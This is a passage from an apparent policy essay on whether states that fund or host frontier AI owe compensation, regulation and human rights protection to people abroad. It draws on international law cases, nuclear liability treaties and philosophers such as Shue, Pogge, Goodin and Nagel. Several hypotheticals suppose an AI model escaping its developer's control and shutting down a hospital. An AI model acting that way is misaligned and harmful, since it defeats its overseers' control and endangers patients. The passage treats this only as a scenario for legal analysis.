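A state can claim compensation for damage it has suffered. Other states can act only if the wrongdoer owed the duty to the international community as a whole, or to a group of states they belong to, such as the parties to a climate treaty, and the duty protects that group's common interest. Under the 2025 opinion, states owe the customary duty to protect the climate to the whole international community. An uninjured state may demand that the wrongdoer stop, give assurances for the future and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim money for itself.

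It is uncertain whether states that fund AI would also owe the whole international community a duty to prevent AI catastrophes. One argument against such a duty is that a catastrophe might damage things like power grids, which are not shared resources like the atmosphere. On the other hand, a danger to all of humanity concerns every state at least as much as damage to the high seas does. The question matters most before a catastrophe, when no state has yet suffered damage and the only useful claim is a demand to stop.

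Finding a court is a bigger obstacle. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular case, accepting the Court's jurisdiction in general, or joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court. Bosnia could sue because the Genocide Convention is such a treaty. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and China and the United Arab Emirates have none in force. Britain's general acceptance excludes some disputes, including those with other Commonwealth countries. A country harmed by an American or Chinese model would therefore need a treaty that covered the dispute, or the defendant's agreement to be sued.

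Winning a case might not secure compensation either. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the compensation claim in 1991, and Nicaragua never received a payment. China, Britain and the other permanent members of the Council have the same veto.

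An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice avoids the problem of consent. The UN General Assembly can request one by majority vote, and no government can veto the request. The Assembly could ask what states owe one another when they host or fund frontier AI. The answer would not bind anyone, but it could settle whether the no-harm principle covers AI, which would strengthen the position of countries that negotiate or sue later. The Court took 28 months to answer the Assembly's question about climate change, from March 2023 to July 2025, and AI developers can produce several generations of models in that time.

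An injured state can also respond to a wrongful act without going to court, by taking *countermeasures*. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a trade concession guaranteed by treaty, that are used to press the wrongdoer to comply. They must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state must normally first call on the other to meet its obligations. It also acts at its own risk, because the countermeasures are unlawful if a tribunal later decides that there was no breach.

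A state can take countermeasures only after another state has breached an obligation. Fear of a catastrophe would therefore not justify them, but a host state's refusal to carry out a required risk assessment might. Their practical value also depends on how powerful the state taking them is. The European Union could put real pressure on the United States by suspending a trade obligation, but a small country that runs its hospitals on American cloud services would probably hurt itself more than the United States.

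### Payment without proof of fault

Liability without fault would remove one of the main difficulties in the Bosnian case. Victims would still have to prove that an AI system caused their losses, but not that better supervision would have prevented them.

The International Law Commission began work on liability for harm from dangerous activities in 1978. According to *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025), it first considered whether states should face a stricter standard. It later turned to a duty of prevention for states and civil liability for the operators of those activities. One of its earlier drafts included the principle that the victim "should not be left to bear the entire loss".

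The resulting eight principles, reproduced in full in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm. Each state should make operators liable for cross-border damage without proof of fault and require them to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. In suitable cases, it should also require an industry-wide fund. If these measures are not enough, the state where the activity takes place should ensure that more money is available. Foreign victims should have remedies at least as good as those for victims at home.

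If governments applied these principles to AI, a company would pay first, then its industry, and the host state would have to make sure the rest was covered. But the principles are not a treaty, and the provisions on payment set out what states "should" do. The principles also place the final responsibility on the state with territory, jurisdiction or control, so a foreign investor would usually not bear it. The operator could also be hard to identify, because it is defined as whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the accident happens, and nobody may fit that definition if a model has escaped its developer's control.

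The International Court of Justice did not settle in 2025 whether states owe anything for harm from lawful conduct. Foster suggests in *What the Court has left for Later, including Liability* that rules on sharing losses could cover greenhouse gases emitted before states should have known of the danger. AI could raise a similar problem. A company might publish a model that every expert considers harmless, and years later someone might find a way to make it dangerous. People could then lose their homes or relatives even though no government had been careless.

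States have accepted strict liability for a few dangerous activities, including oil transport, nuclear power and, under the Space Liability Convention, space launches. Major emitters refused it for greenhouse gases, in part because they thought profitable industry required accepting the damage. Governments that expect AI to make their countries richer have the same reason to refuse strict liability for AI.

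Nuclear power offers the most detailed model. American companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only a limited amount. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought the insurance they could get and the federal government guaranteed further compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how European countries built a similar system under the Paris Convention of 1960. It now has three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together.

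After a nuclear accident, victims claim against the reactor's operator in the courts of the country where the accident happened, and they need not prove fault. The operator is liable even if a terrorist attack caused the accident. In return, the system limits claims. People generally have ten years to claim for property damage and, under newer rules, thirty for personal injury. Germany and Austria objected to making the operator solely liable, because a supplier whose negligence caused the accident might pay nothing.

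The layers add up to €1.5 billion, although a country may provide more. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, which is more than 100 times that total. The treaties also protect only the countries they cover. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris Convention nor its UN counterpart, the Vienna Convention, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the fallout.

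A cap on liability is a form of state support. It lets a company keep all the profit from a dangerous activity while other people bear the largest losses. The American nuclear industry might not have grown as it did without one. A government that offered AI developers a similar cap would become a funding state even if it never gave them any money.

*Duties Owed* (Beatrice Walton, 2017) proposed extending liability for cross-border harm to cyber attacks too small to count as uses of force. In 2014 hackers destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers at Sony Pictures, and the US government blamed North Korea. Walton had difficulty identifying any rule of international law that such an attack violated. Under the proposal, North Korea would have to compensate for the damage because it caused serious harm across a border, whether or not the attack was unlawful.

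Walton's proposal would help countries harmed by a government's own AI agents, since they could claim compensation without first establishing which rule the agents had broken. It would be harder to use against a government that had only paid a private developer, because it concerns state-sponsored attacks. It also depends on a reading of customary law that governments have not generally accepted for software.

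Tran considers whether the nuclear liability system could work for AI and finds several obstacles. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Compulsory insurance on the nuclear scale could shut out poorer countries. A reactor has one operator, usually a large company, whereas a harmful AI product may combine an American laboratory's model with software from a small Southeast Asian firm that could never pay for a disaster. Making the laboratory liable would put the cost on a company with more money, but the laboratory might have had no say in how the smaller firm used the model.

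Tran is also wary of using public money to cover private companies' accidents, because taxpayers would bear the losses while shareholders kept the profits. The case for state backing is stronger where a government is deeply involved in the activity or benefits directly from it, for instance through a public-private partnership. Many funding states fit this description. A government that owns part of a developer, or commissions models for its armed forces, cannot easily argue that its taxpayers have no responsibility for the risk.

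### A bill no state could pay

If an engineered virus made with the help of an American model killed one percent of humanity, 82 million people would die, about 79 million of them outside the United States. At $1 million for each death, the claims from abroad would come to about $79 trillion, not counting illness and economic damage. That rate is low by American standards, since US transport officials have valued a life at more than $13 million.

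If an AI treaty had copied the layers of compensation used for nuclear accidents and capped payments at €1.5 billion, or about $1.7 billion, it would have provided about $22 for each death abroad. Without a cap, the United States would owe more than two and a half times its annual output of roughly $30 trillion. Paying one percent of that output every year, without interest, would take about 260 years, assuming the pandemic had not damaged the American economy. The same claim against the United Arab Emirates as an investor would be about 140 times that country's annual output.

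International law requires a wrongdoer to "wipe out all the consequences" of its act, as an international court held in 1928. No state could do that after an AI catastrophe, even if it admitted everything and wanted to pay, and no payment could reach the people killed.

The threat of having to pay would also be too weak to make the funding state take enough precautions. If the chance of this pandemic were one in 1,000, the expected loss to other countries would be $79 billion. Under the cap, the expected cost to the funding state would be $1.7 million, and a government that considered only its own liability would have no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Even if it stood to lose a whole year's output, its expected cost would be $30 billion, still well below the expected loss to others. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because no insurer has $79 trillion either, and a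 fund that states set up in advance could cover only a small part of such a loss.

Payment afterwards is much more realistic for smaller disasters. An AI failure that did $50 billion of damage abroad would cost nearly 30 times the nuclear cap, but less than 0.2 percent of American annual output, so the United States could pay in full. A cap copied from the nuclear treaties would still limit the victims to about 3 percent of their losses.

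## Human rights duties to people abroad

If a foreign AI model shut down a hospital in Kenya and patients died, the no-harm principle would give a claim to Kenya but not to the patients' families. Kenya's government might decide not to pursue it, perhaps because Kenyan businesses relied on the model's developer. Human rights law gives a claim to the people who suffer the harm, whatever their government decides. However, a state owes these duties only to people under its jurisdiction. Jurisdiction over people outside a state's territory is called *extraterritorial jurisdiction*, and courts disagree about what establishes it.

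Where the link exists, human rights law avoids some problems with the no-harm principle. Courts have applied that principle to lawful but risky activities mainly in environmental cases, whereas human rights "are not limited to specific fields of activity", as the International Court of Justice noted in its 2025 climate opinion. It also matters little whether a danger is physical or travels through software. The UN Human Rights Committee, 18 independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, includes "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services" among the disasters for which states should plan. The Committee also holds that a state can violate the right to life by neglecting a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies.

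### Control over the source of the harm

The Covenant protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". According to Just Security, the US government has read this to mean that the Covenant does not apply outside American borders. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in 2004, in its opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court found that the drafters only wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights from their home state that their country of residence should provide. A state whose army occupies foreign land must therefore respect the Covenant there.

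The Kenyan families' claim needs a broader idea of jurisdiction, because a government that hosts an AI developer does not occupy Kenya or hold anyone prisoner there. General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee's 2018 guide to the right to life, extends jurisdiction to people abroad whose right to life a state's activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". It also requires states to make sure that companies based on their territory respect the right to life when the companies' activities have such effects abroad.

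The word "direct" could exclude many AI cases. A UN Human Rights Committee record of the drafting shows it in square brackets, which usually means members have not agreed on a word, but the final text includes it. If a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital, the effect is fairly direct. If a terrorist uses a model to help design a virus, the deaths may be foreseeable, but a state could argue that the terrorist's decision made the effect indirect.

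Yuval Shany, who led the drafting, and Christof Heyns, another Committee member, told Just Security that the comment adds to the European Court of Human Rights' tests of jurisdiction without rejecting them. The comment does not bind states, but the International Court of Justice has said that it gives "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had reached a similar result in 2017. Colombia had asked it about large construction projects in the Caribbean that might pollute the waters of neighbouring countries. In its opinion OC-23/17, the court held that a person harmed by cross-border pollution is under the jurisdiction of the state where the pollution began, if the activity there caused the violation of that person's rights. The judges reasoned that this state has effective control over the activity and can prevent the harm. The state need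 not control the victim. In its summary of the opinion, the court nevertheless describes jurisdiction outside a state's territory as exceptional, to be assessed restrictively in each case.

In *Sacchi* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted this test for climate change. Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, had complained about Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee held that children abroad could be under these states' jurisdiction, because each state controlled the sources of emissions on its territory and could foresee the harm. But it dismissed the complaints because the children had not first gone to the national courts, so it never decided whether any of the states had violated their rights.

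If this test applied to AI, a host state would have jurisdiction over people abroad harmed by a developer's model, because the state can inspect the developer and stop its work. A state with only a small investment in a foreign developer would not have jurisdiction.

### The European Court's refusal

In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because it controls the source of harm to them. Six young people from Portugal had sued Portugal and 32 other states over their greenhouse gas emissions. The court accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory and that these emissions affect people elsewhere, but it dismissed the claims against the 32 other states for lack of jurisdiction. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese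 courts.

Under the court's earlier decisions, a state has jurisdiction abroad mainly when it controls an area, as in a military occupation, or when its agents have authority over a person, as in an arrest. The applicants proposed that control over a person's interests, such as their health, should also count. The court answered that a state must control the person, not just their interests. It also feared that the proposal had no limit, since almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could then bring a claim against any member state. It noted that *Sacchi* and OC-23/17 relied on a different idea of jurisdiction, which it had never accepted.

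The objection that claims would be limitless is somewhat weaker for AI. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few host frontier developers, and investigators could sometimes trace an accident to one model. But the potential victims would still include everyone on Earth, and the requirement that a state have control over the person harmed applies to AI as much as to emissions. A Parisian harmed by a model that Google DeepMind trained in London would probably fail in a claim against Britain at the European Court of Human Rights.

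A Londoner would have a better chance than someone abroad of succeeding in a claim against Britain. On the same day as *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Switzerland had violated its own residents' rights by doing too little about climate change. The Londoner could argue by analogy that Britain had failed to protect its residents from a dangerous model. Someone abroad might suffer the same injury from the same model but would have no claim against the British government, even though it could have prevented the injury.

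### What the International Court of Justice left open

The International Court of Justice did not settle in its climate opinion when states owe human rights duties to people abroad. Kiribati, Seychelles and Chile had argued that these duties extend beyond a state's borders, according to Columbia Law School's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025). The Court confirmed that human rights treaties apply when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but said it "need not determine" when a state does so, because the answer depends on each treaty. *Caution and Silence*, a law journal article, concludes that the Court neither accepted nor ruled out extraterritorial duties in the climate context.

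The Court also observed that human rights treaties and customary law differ in scope. Columbia Law School's *Human Rights in the ICJ’s Climate Opinion* points out that the Court did not explain how this would affect a case between states. The difference could matter for the United States, which denies that the Covenant applies abroad. Just Security argues that the United States does accept that customary human rights law can apply abroad, and the right to life is widely regarded as part of that law.

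The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may be the next to address the question. It had a request for a climate opinion pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

Even if every court accepted the broad view, few victims of an AI catastrophe could use it against the states most involved in frontier AI. The United States and Britain have not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates has done neither. The United States is also not a party to the American Convention on Human Rights, which OC-23/17 interprets, or the Convention on the Rights of the Child, under which *Sacchi* was brought. France, where the developer Mistral is based, accepts individual complaints to the Committee.

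### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, not only of environmental law.
2. The right to life obliges states to act against grave threats to life, even uncertain ones.
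3. Human extinction caused by AI is a threat of this kind.

They conclude that states must regulate the development of AI.

Druzin and colleagues themselves cite some of the evidence against the premise about precaution. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization found that the precautionary principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. But the argument doesn't need this premise, because the right to life already requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats, and a threat can be foreseeable without being certain.

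The premise about uncertain threats has better support, though the cases prove less than Druzin and colleagues suggest. The European Court held Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people living nearby, about two years after experts had warned the authorities. It also held Russia responsible after water released from a reservoir flooded homes near Vladivostok. Nobody doubted that methane can explode or that reservoirs can flood, only whether and when it would happen, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI is real at all.

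Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to low-lying islands that was 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home, family and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. This reasoning would be weaker for AI, since a government might have no time to act once a catastrophe had begun.

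The closest case to AI may be a 1997 claim by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station, who wanted a court to review the renewal of its licence. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the claim because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a specific, grave and imminent danger. The case concerned the right to a court hearing, not the right to life, and the Court has since become more willing to require protection from dangerous industries. Still, a person who complained today about an AI laboratory's next model would face much the same objection.

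To show that extinction is a real threat, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language-processing software. More than a third agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but they were not asked how probable this was. Government statements, such as the Bletchley Declaration, are better evidence of what a state could foresee. A claimant would not need to prove a risk of extinction, since a pandemic that killed millions would be enough to engage the right to life.

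States that host frontier developers should therefore assess the risk to life, pass suitable laws and supervise the companies, as the European Court of Human Rights requires for other dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues go further and suggest that governments should not authorise an AI product until its developer fully understands its possible harms. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. This requirement would also stop nearly all AI development, because nobody fully understands how current models work.

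The dispute over jurisdiction matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. A model that could kill everyone also threatens people in the host state, who are under that state's jurisdiction on any view. If the government regulates the developer to protect them, it protects everyone else too. The dispute matters most when a government can protect its own people separately. For example, it might require a company to block requests for help with biological weapons from users at home but not abroad.

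### Whether the duty covers funding

Druzin and colleagues' argument concerns regulation and does not by itself require a state to stop funding AI. A state that runs its own AI programme also has a direct duty not to take life arbitrarily. A private developer has no such duty under international human rights law, as Druzin and colleagues accept, and a contract with the state does not make the developer part of the state.

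Two passages in General Comment 36 come closer to covering funding. One recalls that states must not "aid or assist" activities by other states or private actors that violate the right to life. That duty would cover a government that kept paying for a system it knew was killing people unlawfully, but it would be hard to apply to money for training a model that has harmed nobody.

The other passage is more useful because it applies before harm occurs. States that buy or develop weapons or other means of warfare must "always consider their impact on the right to life". On the Committee's view, the Pentagon should therefore have considered the danger to people abroad before paying for "warfighting" prototypes in 2025. The passage would not cover a contract for office software.

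The right to life is harder to apply to an investment abroad. The Emirates are not a party to the Covenant, and a minority shareholder's effect on a stranger's life is hardly "direct", even if a claimant could argue that Abu Dhabi's decision to invest in OpenAI is itself an activity on Emirati territory with effects elsewhere.

### The UN Guiding Principles and an AI contract

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give the most specific guidance for governments that pay companies. Under Principle 4, states should take additional steps to prevent abuses by companies that they own or control, or that receive substantial support from state agencies such as export credit agencies. Where appropriate, states should require these companies to carry out *human rights due diligence*, in which a company looks for ways its business could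 harm people, acts on what it finds and reports the results. Principle 5 calls for adequate oversight of companies that a state pays to provide services that may affect human rights. For ordinary purchases, Principle 6 says only that states should promote respect for human rights among their suppliers.

The principles do not bind states, and by their own terms should not be read as "creating new international law obligations". But a claimant could use them as evidence of what a careful government does, and the Human Rights Committee refers to them in General Comment 36.

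How much human rights duties require of a government depends on the form of its support. If a government bought standard chatbot licences, it would have little to do beyond asking the supplier about its human rights policy. If it lent a developer billions or owned a controlling stake, it should make human rights due diligence a condition of the deal. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts, which paid for development as well as access, fall between these cases.

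The principles were written before frontier AI and contain no model clauses for it. Applied to a contract for a new frontier model, they would support terms such as these:

- Before work begins, the developer assesses how the model could kill or injure people in any country, and it repeats the assessment when tests reveal a dangerous new ability.
- Officials and independent testers see the full results, including anything the company withholds from the public.
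- The government can suspend the work if the developer misses an agreed safety condition.
- The developer reports serious incidents quickly, and the government passes warnings to other countries at risk.
- People abroad can complain and seek compensation on the same terms as people at home.

The Guiding Principles also set a higher standard for foreign investors than binding law does. If Abu Dhabi owns or controls MGX, Principle 4 applies to the fund, which should then examine the risks of the companies it invests in. There is a precedent under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which are also voluntary and draw on the UN principles. In 2013 the Norwegian body that handles complaints under those guidelines criticised the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund over a minority stake in the South Korean steelmaker POSCO, whose planned plant in India threatened to displace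 thousands of people. The body found that the guidelines apply to minority shareholders and that the manager lacked an adequate strategy for human rights risks at companies whose shares it owned.

The Guiding Principles assume that the state will restrain the company, but in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the company asked for limits. Its proposed limit on mass surveillance, however, protected only US citizens. A contract that followed the principles would also have to consider the rights of people in other countries.

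## Whether a government may put its own citizens first

Governments favour their own citizens in almost everything they do, and few people object. They pay pensions to their own old people, build schools for their own children and send a consul when foreign police arrest one of their nationals. A state that funds AI could defend its programme in the same way, by arguing that it answers to its own people and that other governments are responsible for their own citizens' safety. Philosophers have argued over this kind of defence since the 1970s, mostly in debates about poverty and pollution.

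### Equal standing

*Cosmopolitanism* is the view that every person has equal moral standing, whatever their nationality. The moral form holds that a death in Lagos is as bad as a death in Chicago, and that a government needs a reason to treat it as less bad. The institutional form adds that people should live under shared global institutions, such as a world court that no state can refuse or, at the extreme, a world government. Someone can accept the moral form and reject the institutional one, perhaps because they fear a world government would be a tyranny no one could escape. Only the moral form matters for whether a state may endanger its neighbours.

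Equal standing does not require treating everyone alike. In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a burning house with a great public benefactor and your mother inside, and time to save only one. Godwin would have saved the benefactor, asking "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'". Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, notes that people now tell the story mostly to discredit Godwin's answer. But people who would rescue their mother first do not think they may burn a stranger's house to keep her warm.

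The story concerns a duty to help, which philosophers call a *positive duty*. Most people think the duty not to harm, called a *negative duty*, is stricter and depends less on who the other person is. A government that builds hospitals only at home has declined to help foreigners, while one whose factory poisons a foreign river has harmed them. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* points out that even people who believe rich countries owe the foreign poor almost no help accept that these countries must not harm them.

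With dangerous technology, it can be hard to distinguish harming foreigners from failing to protect them. A government that fails to stop a private AI developer could say that it has failed to protect foreigners, not that it has harmed them. That defense is harder to believe if the government pays for the work, because it is then helping to create the danger.

### Hazards moved abroad

In 1977 US regulators banned children's sleepwear treated with Tris, a flame retardant suspected of causing cancer. Some companies then sold the garments in other countries, and Congress held hearings on the practice the following year. By 1984, according to Multinational Monitor (1984), half a dozen American laws required exporters of banned or restricted products to notify the importing government or get its consent.

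In *Exporting Hazards* (1981), the American philosopher Henry Shue considered a related case, in which a company moves a dangerous manufacturing process to a poorer country with weaker safety rules. The company saves money by leaving out protective equipment, and workers there suffer injuries that the equipment would have prevented. Shue argued that the company wrongs these workers, because the duty not to inflict serious physical harm applies to foreigners as well as compatriots.

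The company could offer the same job with the equipment, so it cannot justify leaving the equipment out with the common defence that the workers are better off with a dangerous job than with none. Nor is it excused because the poorer country's government chose its own safety rules. That choice may make the government partly to blame, but one government's neglect of its people does not entitle anyone else to hurt them.

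A state would be doing something similar if it made an AI company block requests for help with biological weapons from users at home but not from users abroad. The company would save a little money or gain a few customers, and people abroad would bear the danger. The comparison is imperfect, because a virus made abroad could also reach the state's own citizens.

Shue's later paper *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) starts from commonsense principles of fairness to consider who should pay to protect the environment. Under one of them, a country that has gained by imposing burdens on others without their consent should bear an extra share of later burdens, at least enough to cancel the advantage it took. By this principle, a funding state that grew rich from AI while other countries bore the risk would owe more than an equal contribution to any global effort on AI safety.

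### Harm done through rules

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge used the negative duty to make a much larger claim, that rich countries harm the global poor and do not merely fail to help them. They do so, he argued, by imposing international rules that predictably and avoidably keep people in severe poverty. For example, other states let whoever controls a government, even a general who has just seized power, sell the country's resources and borrow in its name. This rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. Pogge's proposals included limits on such sales and borrowing, and a "global resources dividend" to fund relief.

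Someone could support these reforms out of a duty to help, as *Human Rights and Positive Duties* (2012) notes. Pogge preferred to argue from harm, because people who deny that they must help strangers still accept that they must not hurt them. His argument requires showing that the rules cause the poverty, which is difficult. In *Poverty, negative duties and the global institutional order*, Reitberger (2008) objects that Pogge fails to separate the harm done by global institutions from that done by domestic policies. If a corrupt government would have ruined its country under any set of trade rules, the rules did not cause its poverty.

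That objection matters less for a catastrophe that starts in a funding state's own laboratories, because that state's part in the harm is much more direct. Pogge's argument could also apply to the rules on compensation. Powerful states have kept the right to refuse the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and a country harmed by a foreign AI model may have no court to turn to. If those states could foresee this and blocked a reasonable alternative, on Pogge's reasoning they would share responsibility for the harm of leaving victims without a remedy, even if their own developers never caused an accident.

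Andrew Linklater, a scholar of international relations, studied how states come to accept duties about harm. *Citizenship, Humanity, and Cosmopolitan Harm Conventions* distinguishes rules that keep order between states from *cosmopolitan harm conventions*, which protect vulnerable people everywhere from avoidable suffering. The legal no-harm principle mostly belongs with the rules between states, while human rights law is closer to the cosmopolitan kind. *Cosmopolitan environmental harm conventions* applies the idea to pollution and describes conventions that do not privilege "the interests of insiders over outsiders".

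Linklater also argued for a duty not to benefit from harm that other peoples suffer. A government that owned shares in an AI developer would have to consider this duty even if it had no control over how the company worked.

*The Harm Principle and Global Ethics* presents two criticisms of a global harm principle. One is that harm is harder to define than liberals suppose, and Pogge's dispute with his critics supports this. The other is that the principle requires too little, since a state could harm nobody and still send no food to a neighboring country during a famine. The second criticism has less force for AI risk, because a state that kept its developers from causing a catastrophe would already have done most of what other countries want from it.

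### What citizenship changes

Goodin noticed that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A government may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, even if this leaves citizens downstream short of water, but it may not do this to a river that flows into another country. It may take a citizen's property for public use if it pays compensation, but it generally may not take a foreigner's. When Goodin wrote, the Price-Anderson Act set a $560 million cap on what American nuclear operators would pay American victims. If a reactor near Detroit had contaminated Canada, the cap would not have limited Canadians' claims under international law.

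One explanation is that a country works like a mutual-benefit society. Citizens put up with a dam or a tax because they gain from other people's sacrifices over a lifetime. Foreigners receive none of the benefits, so the government cannot ask them to carry the burdens. Goodin thought this fitted the different treatment of citizens and foreigners but could not be the real basis of citizenship. Unlike real countries, a true mutual-benefit society would expel people whose disabilities mean they will always cost more than they contribute, and it would admit every guest worker who contributes more than they take.

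Goodin argues that duties to compatriots are general duties to everyone, divided up so that somebody carries them out. If a hundred people swim out to rescue one drowning person, they will get in each other's way, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. In the same way, each state looks after its own citizens because people everywhere are better protected when somebody in particular is responsible for them.

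Goodin's argument justifies putting compatriots first only while the system of each state protecting its own citizens works. People whose own state can't protect them become the responsibility of all states together, just as a patient left without a doctor by a clerical error becomes the responsibility of all the doctors. States that want to press their own citizens' claims therefore have a duty to make sure everyone else has a competent protector. Most people have no such protector against frontier AI, because their governments have no power to inspect the laboratories. Goodin did not discuss such a case, but his argument implies that the United States cannot leave Kenyans' safety from American models to the Kenyan government.

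Goodin used legal rules as a rough guide to moral ones, but the legal rules have changed since 1988. The European Court of Human Rights now holds states responsible for failing to protect their own residents from dangerous industries and climate change, so a government is no longer as free to endanger its own people as Goodin's list suggests. Foreigners now have a weaker claim in that court than residents do. This doesn't undermine the argument from assigned responsibility, which never depended on foreigners having the better legal position.

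### The case for putting compatriots first

In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a sharp distinction between citizens and foreigners. He started from Thomas Hobbes's claim that justice needs a state. On this view, even people who all want to live fairly cannot do so unless each knows that the others will keep the rules, and only a government with the power to enforce the rules can give that assurance.

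A state also has an unusual relation to its citizens, because it forces them to obey laws that it makes in their name. A French citizen who pays French taxes in a sense helps make the tax system, and so can demand that the government justify the inequalities the system produces. French immigration rules may shape the whole life of someone in Mali, but France does not ask foreigners to accept its rules as their own. On Nagel's view, France therefore need not give foreigners' interests equal weight, as long as its rules do not violate their basic human rights.

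If that is right, the United States need not share the profits of AI equally with the rest of the world. But Nagel still recognized two kinds of duty to foreigners. People in rich countries owe some help to anyone facing starvation or early death from preventable disease. Everyone also has certain negative rights, such as the right to bodily safety, that exist before any state does and limit what every government may do. States have a right to be left alone only if they do not harm others.

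Nagel found it hard to choose between his view and cosmopolitanism, but thought his was probably correct. He admitted that it was convenient for people in rich nations, though that does not make it false. Notes from Pomona College's philosophy course *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) raise a stronger objection. People under a dictatorship have little part in making its laws, so Nagel's reasoning seems to give them a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy, which is perverse. This objection applies only to claims to equality. A right to bodily safety that does not depend on any state is the same under both kinds of government.

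David Miller (2005), a British political philosopher, argues in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* that attachments can create special duties when they are valuable in themselves and do not rest on injustice. He thinks a national community qualifies because it gives people an identity and makes it easier for them to govern themselves and look after one another. There would be no such community if nobody owed fellow nationals anything extra, just as a person who did no more for friends than for strangers would not really have friends.

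Miller also holds nations responsible for the results of their collective decisions, so a nation that invests wisely may keep much of what it gains. He rejects global equality partly because it would leave nations with little incentive to manage their affairs well. Miller (2008) explains in *National responsibility and global justice* that this responsibility depends on how far people control their own politics and on the external conditions they face. A country ruined by a drought or a foreign army, for example, did not choose its poverty.

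In a review of Miller's book, Akhtar (2009) describes how people shift between seeing a starving person as a victim and asking what that person might have done to avoid hunger. People exposed to a foreign government's AI project could have done nothing to avoid the risk, because they had no part in the decision. National responsibility then counts against the funding state, since Miller, as Brooks notes, holds nations responsible for the harms from their decisions as well as the benefits. A country that claims the wealth from its AI companies because it chose to build them is also responsible for the damage they do abroad.

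Miller also holds that a state favoring its own citizens must deal fairly with other countries and respect everyone's basic human rights, including the right not to be harmed by a foreign state. Miller and Nagel disagree about why compatriots matter more, but neither makes the duty not to harm depend on citizenship.

### A plant near the border

Suppose a country of 50 million people can build a power plant near its border. Over its lifetime, the plant would save the country's citizens $10 billion, or $200 each. The wind blows across the border, so the danger falls on 10 million people next door. Each would have a one in 100,000 chance of dying because of the plant, so the expected toll is 100 deaths. If the government will normally spend up to $10 million to prevent one death at home, then at that rate the expected loss next door is $1 billion.

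A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses equally, would build the plant because the gain is ten times the loss. So cosmopolitanism does not automatically forbid the plant, and the plant's defenders need not appeal to partiality. Cosmopolitans who think in terms of rights also count foreigners equally, but they would object that the neighbours die so that other people can have electricity.

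Now suppose a $450 million filter would prevent 90 of the 100 deaths. It would cost $5 million per life saved, half of what the government would pay to save a citizen. If the government leaves out the filter because the victims are foreign, it does roughly what Shue's company did. A utilitarian would buy the filter, and Goodin and Pogge would have to condemn a government that refused. It is hard to see how Nagel or Miller could defend the refusal either, because if everyone has a right to bodily safety, a foreigner's right cannot be worth half as much as a citizen's.

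If there is no filter and the plant would save citizens only $500 million, or $10 each, the loss is twice the gain. A government could approve the plant only by valuing a neighbour's life at $5 million or less. Partiality would then be the only justification for the plant, and none of these writers defends using it that way.

Partiality has more appeal when citizens' lives are at stake. Suppose the plant would still kill 100 neighbours, but would save 80 citizens by replacing coal stations whose smoke would have killed them. Compare a health budget that could save either 80 citizens or 100 foreigners. Nagel and Miller could let the government spend the budget on its citizens, and so could Goodin if the foreigners had a capable state of their own. The plant, however, would save citizens by killing other people. A state's special responsibility for its citizens permits it to rescue them first,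 but does not permit it to kill foreigners to save them.

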